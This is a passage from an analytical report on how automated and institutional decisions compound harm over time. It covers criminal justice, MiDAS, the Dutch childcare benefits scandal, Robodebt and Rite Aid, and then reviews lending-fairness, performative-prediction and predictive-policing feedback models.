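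Some researchers follow defendants through the whole process, rather than isolating one decision, to see where racial gaps arise. In records of 34,814 American drug defendants from 1990 to 2006, racial differences in sentence length were fairly small. Larger differences appeared at earlier stages, where officials had more discretion, and affected sentences indirectly. An audit of sentencing that adjusted for pretrial detention would have missed this indirect effect.

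Gaps between groups don't always widen at each stage. Kutateladze, Andiloro and colleagues, in *Cumulative Disadvantage*, followed 185,275 cases handled by the Manhattan district attorney's office. Black and Latino defendants were more likely than white defendants to be detained, to get plea offers that involved custody and to be incarcerated. Prosecutors and courts were also more likely to dismiss their cases. The dismissals may have offset some of the harm. But they could also mean that police had arrested more Black and Latino people on weak evidence, in which case the dismissals corrected an earlier error but didn't undo the time defendants had already spent in detention.

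Kang describes a simulation with five stages from arrest to sentencing, each biased in the same direction, in which a Black offender can expect 2.44 years in prison and a white offender 1.40 years for the same crime. The result is useful for showing how large a gap small biases could produce, but simulations with this assumption can't represent courts in which some stages reduce the gap.

A conviction also affects later cases. In *Perpetuating Disadvantage*, Houlihan (2024) points out that police, prosecutors and judges usually treat criminal records as unbiased measures of past offending. If police stop one group more often, its members will have longer records for the same behaviour. A record may also count more against some people than others. *Is the Impact of Cumulative Disadvantage on Sentencing Greater for Black Defendants?* (2015) reports that prior imprisonment had a stronger effect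 on the odds of pretrial detention for Black suspects.

Some of the disadvantage predates any contact with the police. Sampson and Neil (2024), in *The Social Foundations of Racial Inequalities in Arrest Over the Life Course*, traced arrests between the ages of 10 and 40 among nearly 1,000 people from Chicago. They attribute the large gap in arrests between Black and white people to unequal advantages and disadvantages in childhood rather than to effects specific to race. Later decisions may still have done harm, but a difference in arrest histories can't by itself measure how much.

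### Work after unemployment or a conviction

For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair took turns reporting a drug conviction.

| | No criminal record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants called back | 34% | 17% |
| Black applicants called back | 14% | 5% |

A criminal record halved the callback rate for white applicants and cut it by nearly two-thirds for Black applicants. The experiment covered 350 employers in one city, too few to establish reliably whether the penalty differed by race. It also measured only first responses, so it doesn't show how long the men would have stayed out of work.

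*Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, 2021) compared first-time felony defendants in Harris County, Texas, before and after abrupt changes in how often courts let people avoid a conviction. Over ten years, avoiding a conviction halved reoffending and raised employment by about half. A conviction therefore made a defendant more likely to face the courts again.

Removing a felony from someone's record later may not undo the disadvantage. In *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) studied a Californian county that reduced old felonies to misdemeanours in a nearly random order. People whose records the county changed without their asking were no more likely to find work. Some may never have learned of the change, and others may already have lost years of work experience.

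The evidence on unemployment is more mixed. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to employers and found that callbacks fell sharply over the first eight months of unemployment. The decline was steeper where jobs were plentiful, perhaps because employers there assumed that something was wrong with anyone still unemployed. In *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications*, however, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016) found no such penalty for college-educated women. A gap in work history like Dana's can therefore lead to further rejections, but not with every kind of applicant or employer.

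An early setback can also fade. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) followed Canadian men who finished college when jobs were scarce. A typical recession cut their initial earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as graduates moved to better employers. Graduates with weaker prospects recovered more slowly and less fully, so the average understates how long the loss lasted for some of them.

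Over longer periods, even very large disadvantages can shrink. The National Research Council panel cites research on descendants of enslaved Americans, whose literacy caught up with that of descendants of free Black Americans within two generations of the Civil War. The study did not compare them with white Americans. Recovery after two generations also doesn't compensate the people who suffered the original harm.

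### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to cut costs and replace 400 employees who had reviewed unemployment claims and investigated discrepancies. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) report in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* that MiDAS produced twice as many fraud findings as the manual process and that an estimated 85% of them were wrong. In 2015 alone, the state recovered $56.9 million.

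One cause was how the software treated earnings. An employer might report $6,000 for a quarter in which someone worked six weeks and then lost the job. MiDAS could spread the money evenly over all thirteen weeks, which made it look as if the claimant had hidden earnings while receiving benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for a finding of fraud.

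The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment and interest, so someone accused of improperly taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages to collect the money, and some people went bankrupt or lost their homes.

The state's own later review gives firmer numbers. It overturned 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. The number of people affected is harder to establish because one claimant could have several findings. The lower error rate with staff involved doesn't prove that they prevented errors, since they may have handled different kinds of cases.

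For most victims, MiDAS seems to have made one error with long consequences, rather than many separate errors. The fraud finding led to the penalty, the penalty to seized income, and the lost income to other debts. But Malik and colleagues describe how the number of false accusations overwhelmed the appeals system, so each new mistake also lengthened the wait for everyone else. In 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement of a lawsuit that claimants had filed in 2015.

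### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the childcare allowance rules themselves turned one adverse decision into several. The tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance and settled the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check. If an official found a missing document or a small unpaid part of the childcare bill, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent with the same problem in each of three years could owe three years' allowance, often tens of thousands of euros.

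The debt then made the parent's position worse. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent lost access to an ordinary repayment plan. The authority could also collect the debt from other benefits. A family might therefore lose its childcare, then the job that depended on it, and then part of its remaining support.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that the risk model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch national. On these findings, the software was not solely to blame. The model selected people for checks, while officials, legislation and court rulings made the consequences so severe.

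About 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and the recovery agency has accepted more than half of them as victims. Neither figure measures how many people the risk model wrongly selected, because the first counts applications and the second depends on the compensation rules.

The scandal also shows why the harms that follow a decision aren't enough to measure what it caused. Courts had placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care or with other families. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no indication that being a victim had, on average, raised the chance of a child protection measure. Affected families had more such measures partly because they already had more problems. The debt may still have been decisive for some families, since the finding is an average, and the comparison could adjust only for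 differences recorded in official data. The finding doesn't change the fact that the debts were imposed unjustly.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the same arithmetical mistake about the same kind of person. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income recorded by the tax office. When the figures didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual income in every fortnight.

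Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging does not distort a steady income, so the errors fell mainly on people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. If their earnings were uneven every year, each additional year under review could produce another false debt.

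Recipients had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Those who didn't respond could receive a debt notice with a 10% recovery fee. The agency also used private debt collectors and took money from tax refunds.

The Federal Court of Australia found, when it approved a settlement in 2021, that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. Some of these people might still have owed something under a correct calculation, so the number who owed nothing may be lower. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

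The Robodebt refund programme that the government announced in 2020 covered about 470,000 debts belonging to 373,000 people, so some people had more than one. Harm therefore accumulated through repeated errors as well as through the lasting effects of each debt. The published totals don't show whether the extra 97,000 debts were spread across 97,000 people or concentrated in a smaller group.

### Rite Aid's false matches

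Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with photographs of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct and alerted staff to matches. According to a 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, it produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others, called the police or searched them; one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl.

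The complaint describes one photograph that set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Nearly all the alerts must have been false, since nobody can visit that many shops across a continent in five days. In voice recognition terms, the person in the photograph was easy for others to resemble. The errors all involved one image, but they could have affected hundreds of different customers.

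It is less clear whether the false alerts also fell repeatedly on the same customers. Rite Aid generally kept photographs in its database indefinitely, so someone who resembled a person in one of them could set off an alert on every visit. The Commission also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas, which would put regular customers there at higher risk on each visit. But it published no count of false alerts per customer. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no trial has tested them. The claims in *Mobley v. Workday* have not been tested at trial either.

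### Metrics that would have exposed the harm

An ordinary per-decision audit would have exposed MiDAS's errors, because checking a few dozen findings is enough to reveal an 85% error rate. Person-level metrics would also have shown how much each claimant was harmed. They would have been more important in the other cases, where the same mistake or its consequences kept affecting particular people.

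| System | Useful person-level metric |
|---|---|
| MiDAS | Total money taken from each accused claimant, including penalties, as a multiple of the disputed benefits |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Number of benefits reduced, stopped or reclaimed per family in the five years after a first adverse decision |
| Robodebt | Share of recipients with debts for two or more years, split by how much their income varied |
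| Rite Aid | Share of customers with two or more false alerts in a year |

Government agencies could have calculated the first three figures from records they already held, although the Dutch figure would have needed a comparison with similar families to show what the first decision caused. Rite Aid's figure would have been harder to calculate because the company would have had to recognise the same innocent customer on each visit to count repeated false alerts. That would have meant storing more faces or relying on complaints from people willing to identify themselves.

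## When a decision changes the person: models of lending and hiring

Courts and inquiries usually document harm after it has happened, but a lender or regulator choosing between approval rules needs to predict how each rule will affect people. Researchers have built models to do this, mostly for lending. In these models, a decision changes the person it is about. For example, a borrower who repays a loan looks safer next time, and one who defaults looks riskier.

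### How a loan changes a credit score

The model that most later work builds on comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. It covers one round of lending. A person with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment changes the score by c₊, and default changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change from a loan is therefore

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

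A refusal leaves the score as it was. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x, and τ(x) is the chance that the lender approves someone with that score, the group's average score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

In the paper's credit example, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default takes away 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 225ρ − 150 points, so a loan raises the score on average only if ρ is above two-thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit per loan is 5ρ − 4, counting the profit on a repaid loan as 1, and it breaks even when ρ is 80%. A loan to someone with a repayment chance between 67% and 80% would therefore, on average, raise the borrower's score but lose the lender money.

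Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even score is higher than the score above which a borrower can expect to gain from a loan. A lender interested only in profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, because everyone it approves can expect to gain. If the lender's break-even score were the lower of the two, it could profit from loans that leave borrowers worse off.

In an invented example, group A has 1,000 people in five equal bands, with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The lender approves people from the top band down.

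| Share of A approved | Repayment chance in the last band approved | Average score change across A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes the outcome curve. It rises as long as the next borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds, and then it falls. A lender that maximises profit approves 20% of group A. If something pushes it to approve between 20% and 44%, A's average score rises more than it would have under profit maximisation, which they call relative improvement. Between 44% and about 65%, the average still rises, but by less than it would have, which is relative harm. Approving fewer than 20% is also relative harm. At about 65% the average doesn't change, which is stagnation, and beyond that it falls, which is active harm.

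### Where fairness rules leave the lender

Suppose there is also a better-off group B, in which 70% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest are split equally among chances of 70%, 50% and 30%. Without regulation, the lender approves 70% of B and 20% of A. A regulator then requires either demographic parity (equal approval rates) or equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay), and the lender makes as much profit as the rule allows.

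| Rule | A is a tenth of applicants | A is a third of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% of A approved, score +10.5 | 20% approved, +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 57% approved, +5.7 | 40% approved, +12.0 |
| Demographic parity | 70% approved, −3.8 | 40% approved, +12.0 |

The same parity rule can help group A as much as possible or harm it, depending on A's share of applicants. When A is a tenth of applicants, refusing good borrowers in B is expensive, so the lender meets the rule by approving many more people in A, including some who will probably default. When A is a third, bad loans to A cost too much, so the lender meets the rule partly by approving fewer people in B.

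Liu and colleagues prove that both rules can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity is often the more cautious of the two, but it can even reduce lending to that group. Suppose 30% of the disadvantaged group, A, have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while the other group, B, is split evenly between chances of 90% and 60%. A lender that maximises profit approves only the people with a 90% chance, who make up 30% of A and 50% of B. It therefore approves 79% of the people in A who would repay but only 60% of those in B, because many people in B who would repay have a 60% chance. Equal opportunity requires these two rates to match. If B is much larger than A, the cheapest way to do this is to cut approvals in A from 30% to about 23%.

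They also suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the approval rate for A that raises A's average score the most, with a cap on the profit the lender gives up. In the first example, raising the approval rate from 20% to 40% would cost the lender 100 units, all its profit on A. With a cap of 50 units, the lender would stop at 30%. This approach requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, and a mistake in that estimate could itself cause harm.

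The averages also hide individual losses. At the best approval rate for A, 40%, the lender makes 400 loans, and 80 borrowers default and lose 150 points each. Only 20 default under profit maximisation, while 250 default under demographic parity when A makes up a tenth of applicants. Liu and colleagues leave variation between individuals to future work, so their definition of harm would not cover a group whose average score rises while some members' scores fall sharply.

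### The test on credit scores, and the cost of a refusal

Liu and colleagues tested whether this could happen with realistic numbers, using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on them as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and no rule caused active harm. A lender that cautious refuses many people whom a loan would help, so a rule that raises approvals can do more good. The same is true of a lender that underestimates how likely a group is to repay.

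The result depends heavily on what happens to people who don't get a loan. In the main model, nothing happens to them. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a refused application affects a credit score much less than a default does, and they show how to add a penalty for refusal. Adding one can reverse the ranking of the rules. If each refusal takes 50 points off a person's score, because they turn to more expensive debt or fall behind on other bills, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with a repayment chance above 44%, instead of 67%. In the first example, with A as a tenth of applicants, A's average score now falls by 29.5 points under profit maximisation and by 18.8 under demographic parity. Parity was the most harmful rule when refusals carried no penalty, but it now leaves A's average score more than ten points higher than profit maximisation does.

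### What happens over many rounds

Liu and colleagues stop after one round, partly because they expect general economic conditions to matter more than lending rules over longer periods. But a single round can't show whether individuals are permanently excluded from borrowing. If the round repeats with the same cut-off and refusals never raise a score, anyone below the cut-off stays below it. A borrower less than 150 points above the cut-off who defaults once can therefore never borrow again. In practice, old defaults eventually drop off American credit files, so exclusion is less permanent than in the model, but someone could still be unable to borrow for years.

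Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, ask where repeated decisions eventually leave a group. In their model people are either qualified or not, and a decision changes the chance that they will be qualified in the next round. If s is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and b is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, the qualified share settles at

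b / (b + 1 − s)

Both s and b depend on how often the decider accepts people and on what acceptance does to them. Suppose first that acceptance helps, as when a job builds skills. Qualified people stay qualified 90% of the time if an employer hires them and 70% if it doesn't. Unqualified people become qualified 50% of the time if hired and 10% if not. If the employer hires 60% of a group's qualified applicants and 10% of its unqualified ones, 44% of the group will eventually be qualified. Raising the two hiring rates to 80% and 20% increases that share to 56%.

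If we swap the figures for hired and rejected people, so that rejection spurs people to train and hiring makes them complacent, the stricter employer ends up with a group that is 68% qualified and the more generous one with 62%. A rule that requires more hiring from the group therefore raises its qualifications under the original figures and lowers them under the swapped ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fairness rules can either reduce or increase long-run inequality, depending on what causes qualifications to change and on how the features the decider sees differ between groups.

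A temporary rule can be enough if acceptance does help. Liu and colleagues describe a 2018 model of the labour market by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which demographic parity applies only to temporary jobs. Under the model's assumptions, this leads to an equitable outcome in the permanent job market.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) used simulations instead of proofs. Its lending simulation repeated the same kind of decision on a fixed pool of applicants in two groups. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), a lender that enforced equal opportunity in every round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long term, whereas a lender that maximised profit did not. Even in this simple setting, analysing one round was a poor guide to later outcomes.

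One response is to limit short-term and long-term unfairness together. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, draw a causal diagram that links group membership to every decision in a series. The short-term limit applies to the direct route from a person's group to each decision. The long-term limit applies to the indirect route, in which early decisions change people's features, which then affect a later decision. The two routes correspond roughly to direct and systemic discrimination. The lender then looks for the most accurate rule that stays within both limits. This requires knowing, or estimating well, how its decisions change people.

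### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of feedback in general terms. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a population D(θ), whereas ordinary machine learning treats the population as fixed. The model's error should therefore be measured on D(θ).

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest causes defaults. If it predicted no defaults, 10% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point it predicts adds another half a point. The lender first predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates converge at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point because retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that repeated retraining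 converges to a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. If each predicted point caused more than one extra point of default, the predictions would climb to 100%.

At the stable point, the prediction is exactly right and would pass any test of calibration, yet twice as many borrowers default as would have if the lender had predicted no defaults. Predicting none would also have lowered the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.10. The lender would have been wrong about the 10% of borrowers who still defaulted, but its low interest rates would have made repayment more common and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error on the population it creates. A lender that only retrains on its latest data will end up with the stable model.

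### When a fairer rule is better for the lender too

Valdrighi and colleagues use performative prediction to question the usual trade-off between fairness and profit. A lender in their model minimises

(1 − λ) × (its own loss) + λ × (unfairness)

where λ is the weight on fairness. On existing data, a larger λ always means at least as much loss and no more unfairness. They then let each policy change its applicants and measure both again. If a policy with a larger λ now does at least as well on both counts and better on one, it "post-deployment dominates" the other, and nobody had a good reason to choose the less fair policy.

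This can happen because lending to a borrower exactly at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing today. Suppose the lender breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, and that repaying one loan would raise the borrower's chance of repaying the next to 90%. The next loan would then be worth half a unit to the lender. The borrower has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, so approving them today is worth 0.4 units in the next round, while refusing them is worth nothing. The lender therefore gains from lending slightly below its break-even point whenever repayment makes people safer borrowers.

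Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same 2003 credit data, with a default lowering a person's credit score by 150 points and a rejection lowering it by 50. They measured unfairness as the rejection rate of the worse-off group.

| Points added by a repaid loan | Fairness weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
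| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases.

The result depends on how the regulator defines fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured unfairness by the gap between the groups, the lender could also reduce it by refusing more white applicants, and it raised their cut-off from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender lost more by refusing them than it gained from new loans to Black applicants, and its loss was lowest when it ignored fairness.

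The comparison also counts only the round after the decisions have taken effect, so it leaves out what the lender lost in the first round on borrowers below its break-even point. The loss is small for borrowers close to that point. A borrower with a 78% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.1 units at first and could bring in about 0.3 later if repayment lifted that chance to 88%. A borrower who rises from a 70% chance to 80% costs 0.5 units and does not earn it back in the second round. A lender that adds up both rounds would therefore relax its cut-off less than the table suggests.

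A lender's accuracy can improve while its borrowers become worse off. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment never raised a score and that default still lowered it by 150 points. They judged the lender by accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay, and the lender's accuracy improved. The extra loans had pushed some borrowers into default and lowered their scores, so refusing them the next time counted as correct.

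The same thing can happen to a count of wrongful refusals. If refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do, a lender can reduce its future wrongful refusals by refusing more people now, because those people eventually become bad risks. An evaluator who reassesses everyone's creditworthiness each year would then count fewer errors every year. Judging refusals against people's creditworthiness at the start of the measurement window would avoid this.

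### A simulated town of borrowers

Palit and colleagues built a simulator called Eutopia to study lending over thousands of rounds. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on an American dataset of adult incomes in which men are better off. Repaying a loan makes a person wealthier. Wealth and past approvals in a person's group make them more likely to apply again, so a group that gets fewer loans also applies less. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error. In the runs below, it accounted for how applicants would respond to its policy. Programs that ignored this response mostly ended up approving nearly everyone.

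| What the lender aims for | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The lender met the equal opportunity rule early on, after which the rule had no effect and the lender behaved almost as if it sought only profit. Men started out wealthier, so they applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. Creditworthy men and women who applied were approved at matching rates throughout, but the share of women receiving a loan in any period peaked at 5–7% and then fell, to as little as 1.8%.

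The simulator also tracks individuals, which most of these models don't. Palit and colleagues found that between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan under the equal opportunity rules, while almost everyone received at least one under the equal wealth rules. One version of equal opportunity, which tried to raise the approval rate of whichever group was worse off, finished with an average wealth gap of only 208 and looked like the second-best policy. But the gap varied enormously between runs, and about a quarter of men and a sixth of women never received a loan.

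Aiming for outcomes did not by itself keep the two groups level. When the lender tried to maximise their combined wealth, or the wealth of the poorer group, women's wealth ended up growing seven to ten times as fast as men's. The groups stayed level only when the lender's objective directly penalised the gap between them.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-run fairness requires equal outcomes instead of equal decisions. Their simulator makes that conclusion easier to reach than the model of Liu and colleagues would, because in Eutopia a default doesn't harm the borrower. Approving more people can hurt the lender but never the applicant. A person's chance of default also stays fixed throughout the simulation. Some of the people who never got a loan under equal opportunity may have been likely to default, and if defaulting harmed them, not lending to them could have been kinder. This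 objection applies less to the finding about who applies. Equal treatment of applicants can't equalise the results for two groups if one of them applies four times as often.

### The price of fairness over time

How much profit a lender has to give up depends on how long it is prepared to wait, according to Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They call a policy fair if the gap between two groups' average scores afterwards is no more than a chosen limit. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the best fair policy gives up,

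1 − (best profit under the fairness limit) / (best profit without it)

taken in the worst case.

In a single round, the limit on the gap between groups can eliminate close to 100% of the lender's profit. Suppose a loan to anyone in A raises their score by ten points, while loans to B leave scores unchanged on average and earn the lender nothing. A starts one point ahead, and the gap can't exceed two points. Since the lender can't raise B's average, it can let A's rise by only one point. It can therefore approve only 10% of A and loses 90% of its profit, with no benefit to anyone in B. Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss can be close to 100% even if the two groups' scores are almost identical, provided that the lender never makes a loan that is bad for both sides.

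Over many rounds, the lender can earn more by investing in some borrowers. Jabbari and Wang use the term "investment candidates" for people whose scores would rise with a loan but who would lose the lender money at first. In the credit example, these are the borrowers between 67% and 80%. If the lender keeps lending to them, most eventually reach the maximum score and become as profitable as anyone. The early losses are finite and the later profits continue indefinitely, so the price shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

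The proof needs strong assumptions. Borrowers have to default very rarely, and those with the top score never default. The lender also has to value profits in the distant future as much as profits today. People whose scores a loan would lower never get one, and the fairness limit has to be loose enough to allow for any gap they cause.

For individuals, the details of the investment policy matter even more. In the main version, the lender continues only with borrowers who have repaid every loan, so one default ends a person's access for good. Jabbari and Wang assume this happens to a small share of people, and the group averages can converge without them. Measuring outcomes person by person could reveal a small group who are permanently excluded, some of them because they were unlucky once. In another version, the lender makes each borrower several loans before updating their score. This protects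 people from a single piece of bad luck, but few lenders would agree to it.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than a policy that maximised profit in each round. However, the simulation used only invented scores, and its printed settings conflict with the theory. The lender gains 2 if a loan is repaid and loses 2 if it isn't, so it breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment. The borrower's score rises by 2 points or falls by 14, so the borrower breaks even at 87.5%. Between those two figures, the lender would profit from loans that damage its customers, which the proofs rule out. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the profit-maximising lender was lowering its own customers' scores, which could explain much of the investment policy's advantage.

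### The same denial with different reserves

In most of these models, everyone loses the same number of points after a default or refusal. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Precarity*, which simulates how a series of decisions affects the stability of people's lives. The effects of one bad decision can spread to other parts of a person's life, and in their simulations the lasting damage differed between income classes. They also found that policy interventions could reduce the damage.

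An example shows why reserves matter so much. Two households each save $50 a month, and an agency wrongly denies each of them a $1,000 payment. The first household has $3,000 in savings. It uses $1,000 of that to pay its bills and replaces the money in twenty months. The second has $200, so it borrows the other $800 at 10% interest a month. The first month's interest is $80, more than the $50 the household can pay, so the debt grows. After a year it owes about $1,440, and after two years about $3,450.

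The tipping point is a reserve of $500. A household with exactly that much borrows $500 and pays $50 in interest every month without ever reducing the debt. A household with $600 pays off its debt in about seventeen months. A person-level count would record one wrongful denial for each household, and even the amount denied would be the same. To see the difference, the evaluator would have to measure what each household had before the decision and what it had a year or two later.

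A household's reserves also change the effect of repeated denials. A household with $3,000 could absorb a second denial a year later, and probably a third. One with $600 could recover from a single denial, but another in the following year would push it into debt it couldn't repay. The time between denials can therefore matter as much as the number of denials.

### What the models rest on

The models differ most in what they assume happens to a person after each decision.

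| Model | After repayment | After default | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises by 75 | Score falls by 150 | No change |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, main tests | Score rises by 37.5 to 150 | Score falls by 150 | Score falls by 50 |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | No change |
| Jabbari and Wang | Score rises | Score falls | No change |

The models' results depend heavily on these assumptions. Too much lending can hurt borrowers only if defaults hurt them, and the case for approving more people is stronger if refusals also hurt applicants. None of the four models uses effects estimated from data. Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points as illustrative figures, and Valdrighi and colleagues kept the default penalty and varied the gain from repayment around the original figure.

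The real data these researchers used describes people before the decision. The 2003 credit data, which Jabbari and Wang also used for their single-round tests, gives the distribution of scores in each group and how often people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in roughly the next two years. It contains no later scores for the same people. The missed payments could be on any account, so the data doesn't show how likely someone would be to repay a particular new loan or how that loan would affect them. Eutopia takes its starting population from real incomes but simulates the loans, the defaults and the gains in wealth.

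Palit and colleagues explain why better data is hard to find. An ordinary credit dataset covers one moment under one approval rule, so it contains no repeated decisions or policy changes. Testing several rules on real applicants would mean using some that the researchers expect to do harm. Records from lenders that have already changed their cut-offs could fill part of the gap, if the records followed both approved and refused applicants for several years. Researchers could then compare applicants on either side of a cut-off and measure the effects of a loan and a refusal instead of assuming them, at least for people near the cut-off.

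## When a decision changes the data used for the next one

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses Dana, and her credit file now lists another failed application. The next lender's software treats several recent applications as a sign of risk, so it refuses her too, even though she is as able to repay as before. When only the record changes, correcting it or reassessing the person can stop the harm from continuing, provided somebody notices the mistake. In most of the lending and hiring models, however, a decision changed what people could earn or repay, and correcting a file would not have undone that.

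Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, classify feedback loops by what the decision changes.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies next time | Refused borrowers stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A job builds skills |
| Feature | The record of the person | A refusal lowers a credit score but not the ability to repay |
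| Model | The data used to retrain the software | Only approved loans produce repayment data |
| Outcome | The result the software predicts | A higher interest rate causes a default |

Feature and individual loops are easy to confuse. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a borrower whose score falls after a default is also less likely to repay the next loan. That may be right for someone in lasting trouble. But a borrower who missed payments because of a bank's mistake has a lower score and the same finances as before. (An AI assistant that stores a false note about a user creates a feature loop too.)

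### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model software that sends police where they have found crime before. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, red for A or black for B, and puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The balls represent crime records, and a district's share of them is its chance of getting the next patrol.

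Here is an invented run in which a visit to either district has a 50% chance of finding a crime.

| Day | District visited | Crime found | Balls (A, B) | A's chance of the next patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1, 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 2, 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 2, 1 | 67% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 3, 1 | 75% |
| 4 | B | No | 3, 1 | 75% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 4, 1 | 80% |

A now has three recorded crimes and B has none, although crime is equally common in both. Runs like this are common in this urn, where eight or more of the first ten recorded crimes come from the same district 55% of the time. If the officer chose the district by tossing a fair coin each morning, that would happen only 11% of the time.

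A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every level is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. More historical data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. Ensign and colleagues use figures from Oakland, California, where the two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379 of them. Even if crime in those districts were equal from then on, the first would get about 62% of patrols indefinitely.

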